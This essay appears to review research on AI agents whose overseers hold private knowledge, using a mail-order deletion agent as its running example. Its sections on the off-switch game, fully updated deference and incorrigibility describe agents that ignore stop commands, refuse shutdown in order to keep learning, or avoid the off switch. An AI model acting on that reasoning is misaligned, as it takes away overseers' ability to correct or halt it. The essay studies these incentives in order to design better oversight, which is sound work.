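The mistake can persist even when the results are bad. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an agent copies her and treats its own plays as if they were hers. Playing a machine then counts as 6-to-1 evidence that it is the best one, while losing on it counts as only 3-to-1 evidence against. Each losing play therefore doubles the odds that the agent gives to that machine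 over any other. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, this agent ended up mostly playing a wrong machine. An agent that learned only from results was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives its own icy-road example. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down even when they can't see the ice. A self-driving car that learned from them without the forecast could take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice. Ortega and colleagues distinguish this from misreading someone else's record, the agent's mistake in the earlier example. But both mistakes happen because the expert's choices depended on a fact hidden from the agent.

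Language models learn from text by people who knew things they didn't write down. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model can therefore treat its own earlier words as evidence from an informed writer. The agent at the mail-order company might write in its plan that nobody needs the old records, and later rely on that line as if the owner had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small if the model can observe enough to work out what the writer knew.

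### When copying a better-informed expert works

An agent can sometimes imitate an expert who has private information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the exact condition for a single decision when the agent has only recordings and a diagram of what causes what. Before acting, the agent must be able to observe a set of facts that accounts for every link between the expert's choice and the outcome, except the choice's own effect. If it can, it will match the expert's results by taking each action as often as she does when those facts are the same. If it can't, the diagram alone doesn't guarantee a match, however many recordings the agent has, although the numbers in the recordings sometimes make one possible.

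The icy road fails this test because the mentor's slow driving reveals the ice, and the ice affects the reward. If she slowed down only when her favourite song was on the radio, her reason would still be hidden from the agent, but it would affect the outcome only through her speed. The agent could match her average without knowing about the song.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of drone recordings of motorway traffic. Human drivers react to the tail lights of the car in front, but the recordings don't show those lights. In a simplified version with two speeds, a driver who sees the lights always gets a reward of 1, while an agent that perfectly copies the recorded behaviour averages 0.5.

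Sometimes the agent can observe a substitute for what it lacks. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to a series of decisions and describes a driver who reacts to car horns. A car without a microphone can still match her if its cameras cover the front, back and side, because the horns in the example depend only on what those cameras show. Without the side camera, the car averages 0.5 whatever it does. A complete register of legal holds would work like that camera.

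### Inferring the fact or asking for it

If a hidden fact stays the same for long enough, the agent can infer it from experience. Suppose that each week on the road is either entirely icy or entirely dry. The agent can drive fast on Monday, learn from the reward which kind of week it is, and choose the right speed for the other six days. It would average 0.76, close to the mentor's 0.8. Vuorio and colleagues' method does this by training a model to infer the hidden factor from how the world responds, not from the agent's own choices. It assumes the factor stays constant throughout each run. The agent must also be able to recover from a mistake on Monday, so this wouldn't work if driving fast on ice were fatal.

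Another fix is to ask the expert what she would do in situations the agent has reached through its own actions. In Ortega and colleagues' version, the agent predicts the expert's next action and takes its own, and then the expert reveals what she would have done. Recordings can't easily replace her, because once the agent does something different from the recording, the recording no longer shows what would happen next, and another recording may come from a situation with different hidden facts. Vuorio and colleagues later proved that recordings alone can be enough in theory, but their proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length.

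Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, compared the two approaches on a version of the five-machine problem. In some settings, the agent that learned only from recordings picked a machine at random and was still playing it after 2,000 rounds, so it was right about one time in five. The agent that learned through interaction matched the expert in every setting where the results gave any information about the right machine. Their guarantee holds only if the agent can eventually identify the hidden context and recover from early mistakes. They exclude contexts that change throughout a run and show up for only a single step, because history doesn't help in those cases.

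Ice that comes and goes at random each day is that kind of context. If the agent asked the mentor what she would have done on each past day, it would learn only that she drives fast half the time. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, allow hidden facts to change over time and accept that exact imitation is then impossible. Their agent aims for the best estimate of the mentor's action given the history, but that action can still be bad. If the mentor drives at 80 km/h on dry roads and 30 km/h on ice, the best estimate with no clue about the ice is 55 km/h, which is too slow for dry roads and too fast for ice.

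In this case the agent needs to know whether there is ice today. Asking raises its average from 0.6 to 0.8, so the question is worthwhile if any loss from asking is less than 0.2. An agent with no concept of ice can get the same 0.8 by letting the mentor choose the speed. But unlike the mentor's choice of speed, the answer about the ice could also help with other decisions, such as whether to postpone a delivery.

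### Language models with better-informed teachers

Developers face the same problem in self-distillation, a way of training language models in which a copy of the model gets extra information, such as the correct solution, and acts as the teacher. The student sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's choice of each next word. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), both started from failed attempts by a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher reached a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student. The paper also proves that the student can at best learn the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the teacher might have seen, much like the agent that drives fast on half the days at random.

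In an extreme case, the student learns nothing. *PAST* (2026) describes a task in which a model must write a row of identical digits, all 0 or all 1. The student picks each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher privately receives a random 0 or 1 and repeats it throughout, so it never fails. The student can't see that digit, so from its point of view the teacher is equally likely to recommend 0 or 1 at every position. Training changes nothing because the student already picks 0 and 1 with equal probability.

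A teacher that has the answer may also set a bad example of how to handle doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that models with more information wrote shorter reasoning and expressed less uncertainty. A student that copies this style may sound as if it has the answer when it doesn't, and an agent with that habit would be less likely to ask for the information it lacks. The effect of extra information varies between models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, describes work in which the extra information lowered the scores of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models trained to follow instructions.

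*RAIL* (2026) proposes restricting the teacher to information that the student can also recover. On the icy road, a mentor who could not use her knowledge of the ice would always drive slowly. The agent could copy her exactly and earn 0.6, which is better than 0.55 but wastes what she knows.

### Guarantees for asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. In each round, the agent sees an input, then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in every round. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

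The paper first proves that this is impossible in general. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions, where advice about one region doesn't help the agent with the others. The agent has to guess in most regions, and the small risks add up.

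The guarantee applies if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The difference between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe then goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help. The agent mostly follows the policy it has learned so far. It asks in a small random share of rounds, and whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

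The rate at which the agent asks questions may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each input, the proven limit on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million rounds would be about 100,000 questions for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. These are worst-case limits, and an agent might need to ask far fewer questions.

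Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions have permanent effects. Both papers assume local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|payoff here of the mentor's action here − payoff here of her action there| ≤ L × distance from here to there

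L is a fixed number. Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a more nuanced description of the spots would treat the two as dissimilar. This argument is reasonable when the agent's input contains the relevant difference, but no description can separate a dry day from an icy one if the input is the same on both.

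In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor always chooses the same action when the agent's input is the same. A mentor who reacts to ice the agent can't see breaks this rule. If their algorithm ran on the icy road anyway, every day would look familiar to the agent once the mentor had demonstrated both speeds. From then on, the agent would ask for help only in randomly chosen rounds. It wouldn't learn from its own skids either, because it never sees payoffs.

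### Should an agent ever stop deferring?

Cohen and Hutter prove that deferral fades to zero, and both papers on asking for help treat becoming self-sufficient as a goal. This makes sense for judgments that the agent can learn, such as how the owner weighs storage costs against customer history. But if new private facts keep arriving, the agent can't learn them in advance. Suppose the ice still comes at random each day, and the agent defers on a share q of days and drives slowly on the rest:

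Average reward = 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q)

Shortfall against the mentor = 0.2(1 − q)

In this example, an agent can match the mentor only by deferring every day. If the penalty for each deferral is less than 0.2, the agent should defer every day. If it is more, the agent should always drive slowly and never defer. Gradually deferring less can be the best policy only if the penalty changes.

Most private facts last longer than a day. If icy and dry spells each lasted a month and began on known dates, the agent would need to ask only once a month, but it would have to ask as often in its tenth year as in its first. An agent should therefore defer less over time, until it defers about as often as relevant new facts arrive, a rate that may be well above zero. After a few months, the agent at the mail-order company could stop asking how the owner feels about storage costs, but it should keep checking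 for legal holds as long as new lawsuits are possible.

An agent may defer to its overseer less and less because it has learned her job, or because its models cannot represent what she sees, as on the icy road. In either case, she may conclude that it has learned her job. Comparing its results with hers would help to show which has happened, provided that she still makes some of the decisions herself.

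Most checks for new holds will find nothing, and the agent can't use its own uncertainty to decide when to check, because a new hold may exist only in the lawyer's notes. The company therefore has to base the timing of checks on something the agent can see, such as a request for permanent deletion or the start of a new week.

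## Does the overseer's private knowledge give an agent reason to accept being stopped?

An agent that checks for new holds every Monday may still delete a protected record on a Thursday, and the owner's last defence is to stop it. An agent that cares only about finishing its task has a reason to prevent her from stopping it, because it can't finish if she switches it off. But the owner may know something the agent doesn't, and if the agent wants what she wants, that could be a reason to let her stop it.

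### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a simple model. A robot is considering an action that would give a human some amount of utility, U. It wants U to be high but doesn't know what U is. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose she knows U and stops the robot only if U is negative. The options are then worth:

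Act = E[U]

Switch itself off = 0

Wait = E[max(U, 0)]

E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, with an average utility of 30, so asking is worth 18. If the range were −10 to 90 instead, Rob would be 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and asking would be worth only slightly more than booking, 40.5 compared with 40.

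This works only if the robot treats a stop as evidence about U. A lightning strike can also switch a robot off, but the robot learns nothing about U from it, so it has every reason to avoid being struck. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that if an agent treats its goal as settled and a human's intervention as uninformative, it can only lose by being overridden.

U depends on facts as well as preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew exactly what the human wanted could still lack "some key datum" and do something the human knows to be disastrous. The legal hold is one such fact. But an agent that has never thought of legal holds and sees no other danger expects to gain nothing from waiting, and it can explain a stop only as the owner's mistake.

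Human error weakens the incentive even for an agent that has doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

Gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises as U rises, and C is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. In the toddler example, σ² is small because the car knows it should drive safely to school, and S is small because the toddler's choice depends little on how well the car drives.

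Even a small error rate can remove the gain from asking. In the hotel example with the range of −10 to 90, suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Asking her and doing what she says is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob does better booking without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Neth points out that Rob would still lose nothing by listening to her and then choosing for himself. But if she is wrong 2% of the time, he would book the hotel whatever she said. He has a reason to defer only if her answer is reliable enough to change his mind.

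Designers could try to strengthen an agent's incentive to accept being stopped by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the agent less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose between.

### When both sides have private information

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), too, only the human has private information. But at the mail-order company, the agent has read files the owner has never opened. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

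In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code gives 0, and running it gives:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
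|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for the user's decision, she learns nothing about the code. She refuses to run it on version 1.0, where the result would average −1, and allows it on version 2.0, where it would average +2. The average result across the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

Without messages, the agent's best policy is to run legacy code at once and wait if the code is modern. The user again refuses on version 1.0 and allows the code on version 2.0. This gives an average of (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. Waiting now also serves as a message, because a user who knows the policy can infer from it that the code is modern.

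If she tells the agent which version she has, it can run the code only when the two match. The average is then (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, the highest possible, and the agent decides alone.

| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Agent doesn't know the version and never asks | 0.5 |
| Agent always waits | 1 |
| Agent runs legacy code at once and waits with modern code | 1.75 |
| Agent learns the version and decides alone | 2 |
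| User learns the code type and decides alone | 2 |

Garber and colleagues also proved general results about redundant observations, meaning one side's observations that add nothing relevant to what the other side has observed. If the agent's observations are redundant, at least one optimal policy has the agent always wait for the human. If the human's are redundant, at least one optimal policy has the agent never wait. Neither side needs to know everything for these results to hold.

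Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always wait, and the average result is 1. If she can see the whole number, she can refuse the code on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1. Both choices are right for type B code and wrong for type A, so the agent should run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, for an average of 4/3. Garber and colleagues found that giving the agent less information can also make it defer less.

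The result about communication matters most for missing context. If the human can tell the agent everything she observes, at least one optimal policy has the agent never defer to her. The proof assumes that the human and the agent want the same outcome, that getting her feedback doesn't reduce their payoff, that she chooses rationally, that both know how the game works, and that they play it only once.

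Every measure that gives the agent missing context, such as a register of holds or a shared calendar, improves its decisions but also weakens this particular reason to defer. The agent may even come to expect a loss from deferring. Suppose it is certain, and right, that deleting a batch would gain 10 points, and the owner wrongly refuses 5% of the time. Waiting for her decision would then gain only 9.5 points on average.

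Conversely, if the agent can communicate everything it observes, at least one optimal policy has it always defer. In the File Deletion Game, telling the user the code type also gives a payoff of 2. So a company that wants a person to keep the decision could inform that person instead of the agent, a problem that *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also models. But the code type takes one word to convey, while the agent at the mail-order company would have to convey thousands of files.

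### An agent that has learned enough

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how obedience changes as an agent learns. In their model, a human who knows her own preferences but sometimes gives bad orders issues one order each round, and the robot decides whether to follow it. They proved that if she ever makes mistakes, a robot that correctly infers her preferences from her orders and acts on those preferences does better on average than one that always obeys. In simulations, the robot's obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

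That is good for her if the robot has learned the right thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, concerns a robot that hasn't. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, explains it with an AI that thinks humans want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and the humans rush to switch it off.

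The AI now knows that blue paperclips were wrong. Letting the humans take over may be better than guessing between the other two. But by its own standards, it would do better still to refuse to shut down, find out which of the two the humans prefer, and make that. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself from the start. So its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but not to let them stop it.

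Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the robot learns only from the human's decision about the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If Rob could read Alice's old messages and work out exactly what she thinks of the hotel, he would get the same 18 without giving her a say. If she sometimes answered wrongly, he would do better by relying on the messages than by asking her.

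Russell replied that a well-designed agent starts with a broad range of possibilities and narrows it gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously. Continuing to observe is also an action that people may object to, for instance if the agent is a robot blocking a railway line, so the agent should let them veto that too unless observing is certain to be harmless. In his view, the AI in the example is fixed on paperclips and staples only because its designers ruled out everything else.

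Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before the agent is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to leave the agent with badly wrong values at that point. The post concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

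The owner loses little when the agent stops deferring if its final model is right, but if the model is wrong, she needs the off switch most when the agent sees no reason to let her use it. The agent's uncertainty can't protect her, because the agent is no longer uncertain about anything it thinks it can find out.

An agent may also never be sure what people want from watching them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent can remain uncertain of the right goal, even when the person acts perfectly, if her actions are also best for another goal. For example, an owner who moves old orders to an archive may care about her customers or be worried about auditors. The agent then has a reason to ask which it is, but if it thinks no answer could settle the question, it will act on its best guess.

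In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was missing some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. Suppose an owner tells an agent to keep a record that looks worthless. If the agent can't represent her reason, it is more likely to treat the order as a mistake.

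They proposed a test for this in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence about her preferences. A robot with the right features nearly always would have. If it often wouldn't have, it is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

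The test fails if the agent can't see the difference between what the human does and what it would do. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that treats a good action and a bad one as the same. Suppose the owner always copies a folder to a backup drive before she clears it, but the agent sees only that she clears it. It predicts her behaviour perfectly, passes the test, and then clears folders without copying them.

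### New facts keep arriving

One reply to the objection is that an agent never finishes learning, because new private facts, such as legal holds, keep arriving.

This can be a strong reason to accept a stop, even from an owner who makes many mistakes. Suppose that in one batch in 200, a new hold has come up since the agent last checked. The owner always presses stop when this happens, but she also presses it by mistake in 5% of the other batches. After a stop, the chance of a hold is:

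0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 9.1%

About ten stops in eleven are therefore mistakes. But if a harmless deletion gains 10 points and a wrongful one loses 1,000, as before, continuing after a stop has an expected value of about −82 points. The agent should stop, and would still be right to as long as more than about one batch in 2,000 had a new hold. Alice's small error rate was enough to make Rob ignore her because a bad hotel booking did so little harm.

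However, the calculation supports pausing more strongly than it supports giving up the decision. The agent could stop, ask the owner why she pressed the button, and then decide for itself. If she can explain, it no longer needs her to choose. Her private knowledge gives the agent a reason to leave the choice to her only if she can't pass it on in time or can't put it into words.

The reply works best for situational facts, such as the migration, because they change often and may not be in any record. It weakens as the company gives the agent better access to calendars, messages and phone notes.

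When the overseer's private knowledge concerns constraints, the agent's reason to accept being stopped depends on how often new constraints appear and how quickly somebody records them. If the lawyer immediately entered every legal hold in a register, the agent could check the register and would learn nothing about holds from the owner's stop. A constraint may also count against stopping. If a privacy law required the company to delete a customer's data by midnight, an agent that knew this would have a reason to carry on when the owner mistakenly told it to stop.

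The reply is weakest for values, because people's preferences usually change slowly and an agent can learn a lot about them from past decisions. But if the owner has not yet formed a preference, the agent has none to discover and can at most predict what she would choose.

The reply also doesn't apply to an agent that is unaware of the danger, unless the agent allows for dangers it has never considered. By the same calculation, it should stop if it thinks there is more than about a one in 2,000 chance that the owner knows of such a danger and that it is equally serious.

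### Reasons that do not depend on who knows more

An overseer may have the right to stop an agent even when the agent knows better. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares this to a doctor who is confident that a patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep, but expects him to refuse it. The law requires his consent, so however much she learns about anaesthetics, she must ask him and may not slip the drug in with his other medicines.

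Authority and knowledge can belong to different people, so an agent shouldn't simply defer to whoever knows most. A former employee may know more about the old records than the owner does, so a warning from him is a good reason to check them, but he has no right to give the agent orders. The owner does have that right, but she can't authorise the destruction of evidence.

The agent's values may also be flawed, in which case it can't trust its own judgement about when to defer. Carey shows this with an example of a programming error. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 in one situation and −50 in another, equally likely one. Only the human knows which situation the agent is in. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 54 in the bad situation instead of −50.

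A faulty agent prefers the risky action in both situations, so nothing the human knows can change its choice. An ordinary stop command doesn't help, because the agent ignores that too. There is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty and the situation is bad, which takes 2.5 points off the expected result. The human can never gain more than 2 points, so she should expect a loss whatever she does.

The result changes if the programmers make the agent obey stop commands automatically. The human can then always recommend the safe action and stop the agent if it does anything else. She gets 1 point from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. She doesn't use her private knowledge, so the off switch would be just as valuable if the agent knew everything she knows.

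But the problem returns if a faulty agent can avoid the situations in which the stop command works. Carey considered two ways to prevent this. A large reward for shutting down made the agent shut itself down even when it was working properly. A reward equal to what the agent expected from carrying on worked only if the agent lost some reward by avoiding the off switch. Carey recommended a small stop module, separate from the agent's values and simple enough to verify, and an agent with no incentive to remove it. Carey presented this as a goal and didn't provide a design.

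Training is another possible source of deference. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the Off-Switch Game as a special case, the agent's incentive to allow oversight comes from the rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about what the human wants. Developers can also require deference in the rules they publish for their models. Deference that comes from training can last after the agent has learned everything the overseer knows, but only if the training worked.

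An agent can accept being stopped without asking before everything it does. In Garber and colleagues' model, acting without asking also means disabling the off switch, but a real agent can act without asking and leave the off switch working. For example, once it knows the operating-system version, it can run the right code without asking and still stop if the user tells it to. A company can therefore let an agent ask less as it learns more, and still require it to stop on command.

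Unconditional obedience can also be dangerous. *ARCHES* warns that people could die if an AI system running a city's electricity grid shut down because one person told it to. It also points out that a self-driving car or an aircraft can't safely stop steering, so a good shutdown has to hand control to somebody who can take over. At the mail-order company, an agent that stopped halfway through the migration could leave records missing from both systems. The company should decide in advance who may stop the agent and what state it must leave the records in.

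## How do the agent's explanations affect what the overseer can supply?

An owner can stop a bad deletion only if she realises that it is bad, and that depends partly on what the agent tells her. At the mail-order company, neither the owner nor the agent has any reason to bring up the lawsuit. The owner knows about it, but an order to clear disk space doesn't make her think of it, and she doesn't know that it matters to the deletion. The agent knows what a legal hold is and would see at once why the lawsuit matters, but it has never heard of the lawsuit.

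### Why groups fail to pool what they know

People have similar trouble with each other. In what psychologists call a hidden profile, facts are spread across a group so that no member alone can see which option is best, although the whole group could. Stasser and Titus (1985) first demonstrated the problem in an experiment, in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*.

A psychology textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a simplified version in which three people choose between two candidates. Four points favour candidate A and three favour B. Each member knows all three points for B but only two of the four for A, one that everybody knows and one that nobody else knows. Each member therefore sees B leading by 3 to 2, although the group's combined information puts A ahead by 4 to 3. When every member had all the information, groups chose A 83% of the time.

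*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. The main problem is that people talk about what everybody already knows. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided.

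One reason suggested in *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* is that group members may rate each other as more capable when they mention things the others already know. Leaders and experts have less to prove, and they bring up more of what only they know. That is mildly encouraging for the mail-order company, where the owner has no need to impress her agent. But every fact that people held in these experiments was plainly about one of the candidates, so they only had to mention it. The owner has a harder task, because a lawsuit isn't obviously relevant to disk space.

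An agent could easily copy some remedies from this research. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, summarising a research review, reports that people mention more of what only they know when told to recall relevant facts before the meeting. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups using a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that simply talked, but had more personal friction. The paper cautions that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. An agent can argue against its own plan without offending anyone, but it can raise only the objections it can think of.

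### What a list of inputs can reveal

An explanation helps the overseer if it lets her notice what is missing. Suppose the agent reports that it chose records by age, size and the date someone last opened them. She may then notice that none of these criteria concerns the law.

People can certainly make use of a fact that an AI system lacks, at least when the fact is in front of them. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, had people estimate the prices of 15 Californian houses. Their model knew the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants saw the same data as the model, and others also saw a photograph of the house. All of them learned that the model had never seen the photographs. For each house they made their own estimate, saw the model's estimate with a range of uncertainty, and then gave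 a final answer. The average errors, from the 101 people left after the researchers removed outliers, were:

| | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person after seeing the model's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

Only the people with photographs did significantly better than the model alone. The photograph was worth about $50,000 to someone working alone and about $12,000 to someone who had the model's estimate. Some of that drop is natural, since the model already accounts for much of what makes a house expensive, but some may come from people combining the photograph and the estimate badly.

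Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied that second possibility in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They suspected that people follow a rule they call naive advice weighting:

Final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

The mistake is to use the same weight w every time, whether or not the person knows something the algorithm doesn't. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for both umbrellas and sun hats. A shop manager has no special knowledge about umbrellas and would have guessed 80, but she knows about a festival that will push sales of sun hats to 140. If she averages her forecast with the algorithm's each time, she predicts 90 umbrellas, which is a worse forecast than the algorithm's, and 120 sun hats, which includes only half of the festival's effect. She should have kept the algorithm's forecast of 100 for umbrellas and used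 her own forecast of 140 for sun hats.

In their first experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended to follow this averaging rule, which raised their error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even when its inner workings stayed hidden. In a third experiment, steering people away from averaging and towards changing the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information cut the error by 34%.

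So a plain list of inputs, with no account of the reasoning, was enough to help. There is weaker evidence for pointing directly at what the algorithm lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, with 664 people and another set of house prices. Everyone saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that used only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. People practised on 12 houses, learning the real price after each, and then estimated 12 more without feedback. One group heard nothing about the missing inputs, another got a single notice at the start, and a third got the notice and also saw the three facts highlighted for every house.

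In the group with constant highlighting, a combination of the model's prediction and the three missing facts explained people's estimates much better than in the other groups, mostly because people with a lot of house-hunting experience stopped ignoring the model. One participant who had seen only the initial notice disregarded the model completely because of the missing information. But the highlighting didn't make people significantly more accurate. Their estimates were closer to the true price than the model's by an average of $17,466 without any notice, $15,560 with the initial notice and $20,226 with the constant highlighting. Among people with less experience, the initial notice alone made the errors larger.

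The task may explain the lack of improvement. With eight facts on the screen and feedback on every practice house, people in all groups learned to use the materials rating and the bathrooms anyway. Holstein and colleagues think prompts might matter more when there is too much information to scan. A list of gaps can also mislead. In their study, heating added almost nothing to what the model could already infer, but during practice the notices led less experienced people to give it weight.

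A bigger difference between the two designs for the mail-order company is that an agent can always say what it used, but can't list a gap it has never thought of. The researchers could highlight the missing facts because they had removed them. When the agent only says what it used, the owner has to notice the gap herself. No participant in the house-price experiments had to do that, because every missing fact was already on the screen.

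### When a good explanation makes things worse

Suppose the agent writes that the records are nine years old, that the company needs to keep them for only seven years for tax, that nobody has opened them since 2019, and that deleting them will save $40 a month. These statements are all true, as the owner can confirm from the files, and the conclusion follows from them. The explanation makes her more confident in the deletion but doesn't help her think of the lawsuit.

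This resembles a group with a hidden profile. The explanation consists of facts the agent has and the owner can easily look up, so it keeps her attention on what they share. A longer, more careful explanation would keep it there longer. Wen and colleagues' research agents had the same weakness, since their citations were about as reliable when the report answered the wrong question as when it answered the right one.

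Experiments on explanations give some support to this worry. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations did not reliably improve the joint performance of people and AI systems that were about equally accurate. Holstein and colleagues describe other studies in which explanations backfired, leading people to accept large errors they might otherwise have noticed. Those errors were visible in the material people had, so there is little reason to expect explanations to do better with a missing legal hold, which the agent's account doesn't show.

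Repeated advice can also change the judgments people make before they see the advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 people estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Each person judged 50 defendants, making a first estimate for each without help. Some people never saw the algorithm's estimate, some saw it for every defendant and could then revise their own, and others saw it only for some defendants.

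Over the session, people who always saw the algorithm's estimate began to make first estimates that resembled the algorithm's. The clearest sign was that they almost stopped predicting zero risk, apparently because the algorithm never did. People without advice predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did.

This is evidence about constant exposure to advice. It doesn't show that seeing advice first is worse than seeing it second, because everybody in the experiment guessed first. It does suggest that guessing first doesn't fully protect people's judgment. An owner who reads a hundred proposals that cover only age and size may start to think about old records in those terms. She may then be less likely to mention a customer's history, even when the agent asks her before it recommends anything.

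### Asking before recommending

An agent can ask for the owner's knowledge before it reveals its plan, or it can present the plan and ask whether she objects. Evidence from numerical predictions favours getting her view first. Noti and Chen based their design on an earlier experiment about the same defendants, in which people predicted best when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. But in 36% of those predictions the person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of these cases people made their estimate worse after seeing the algorithm's.

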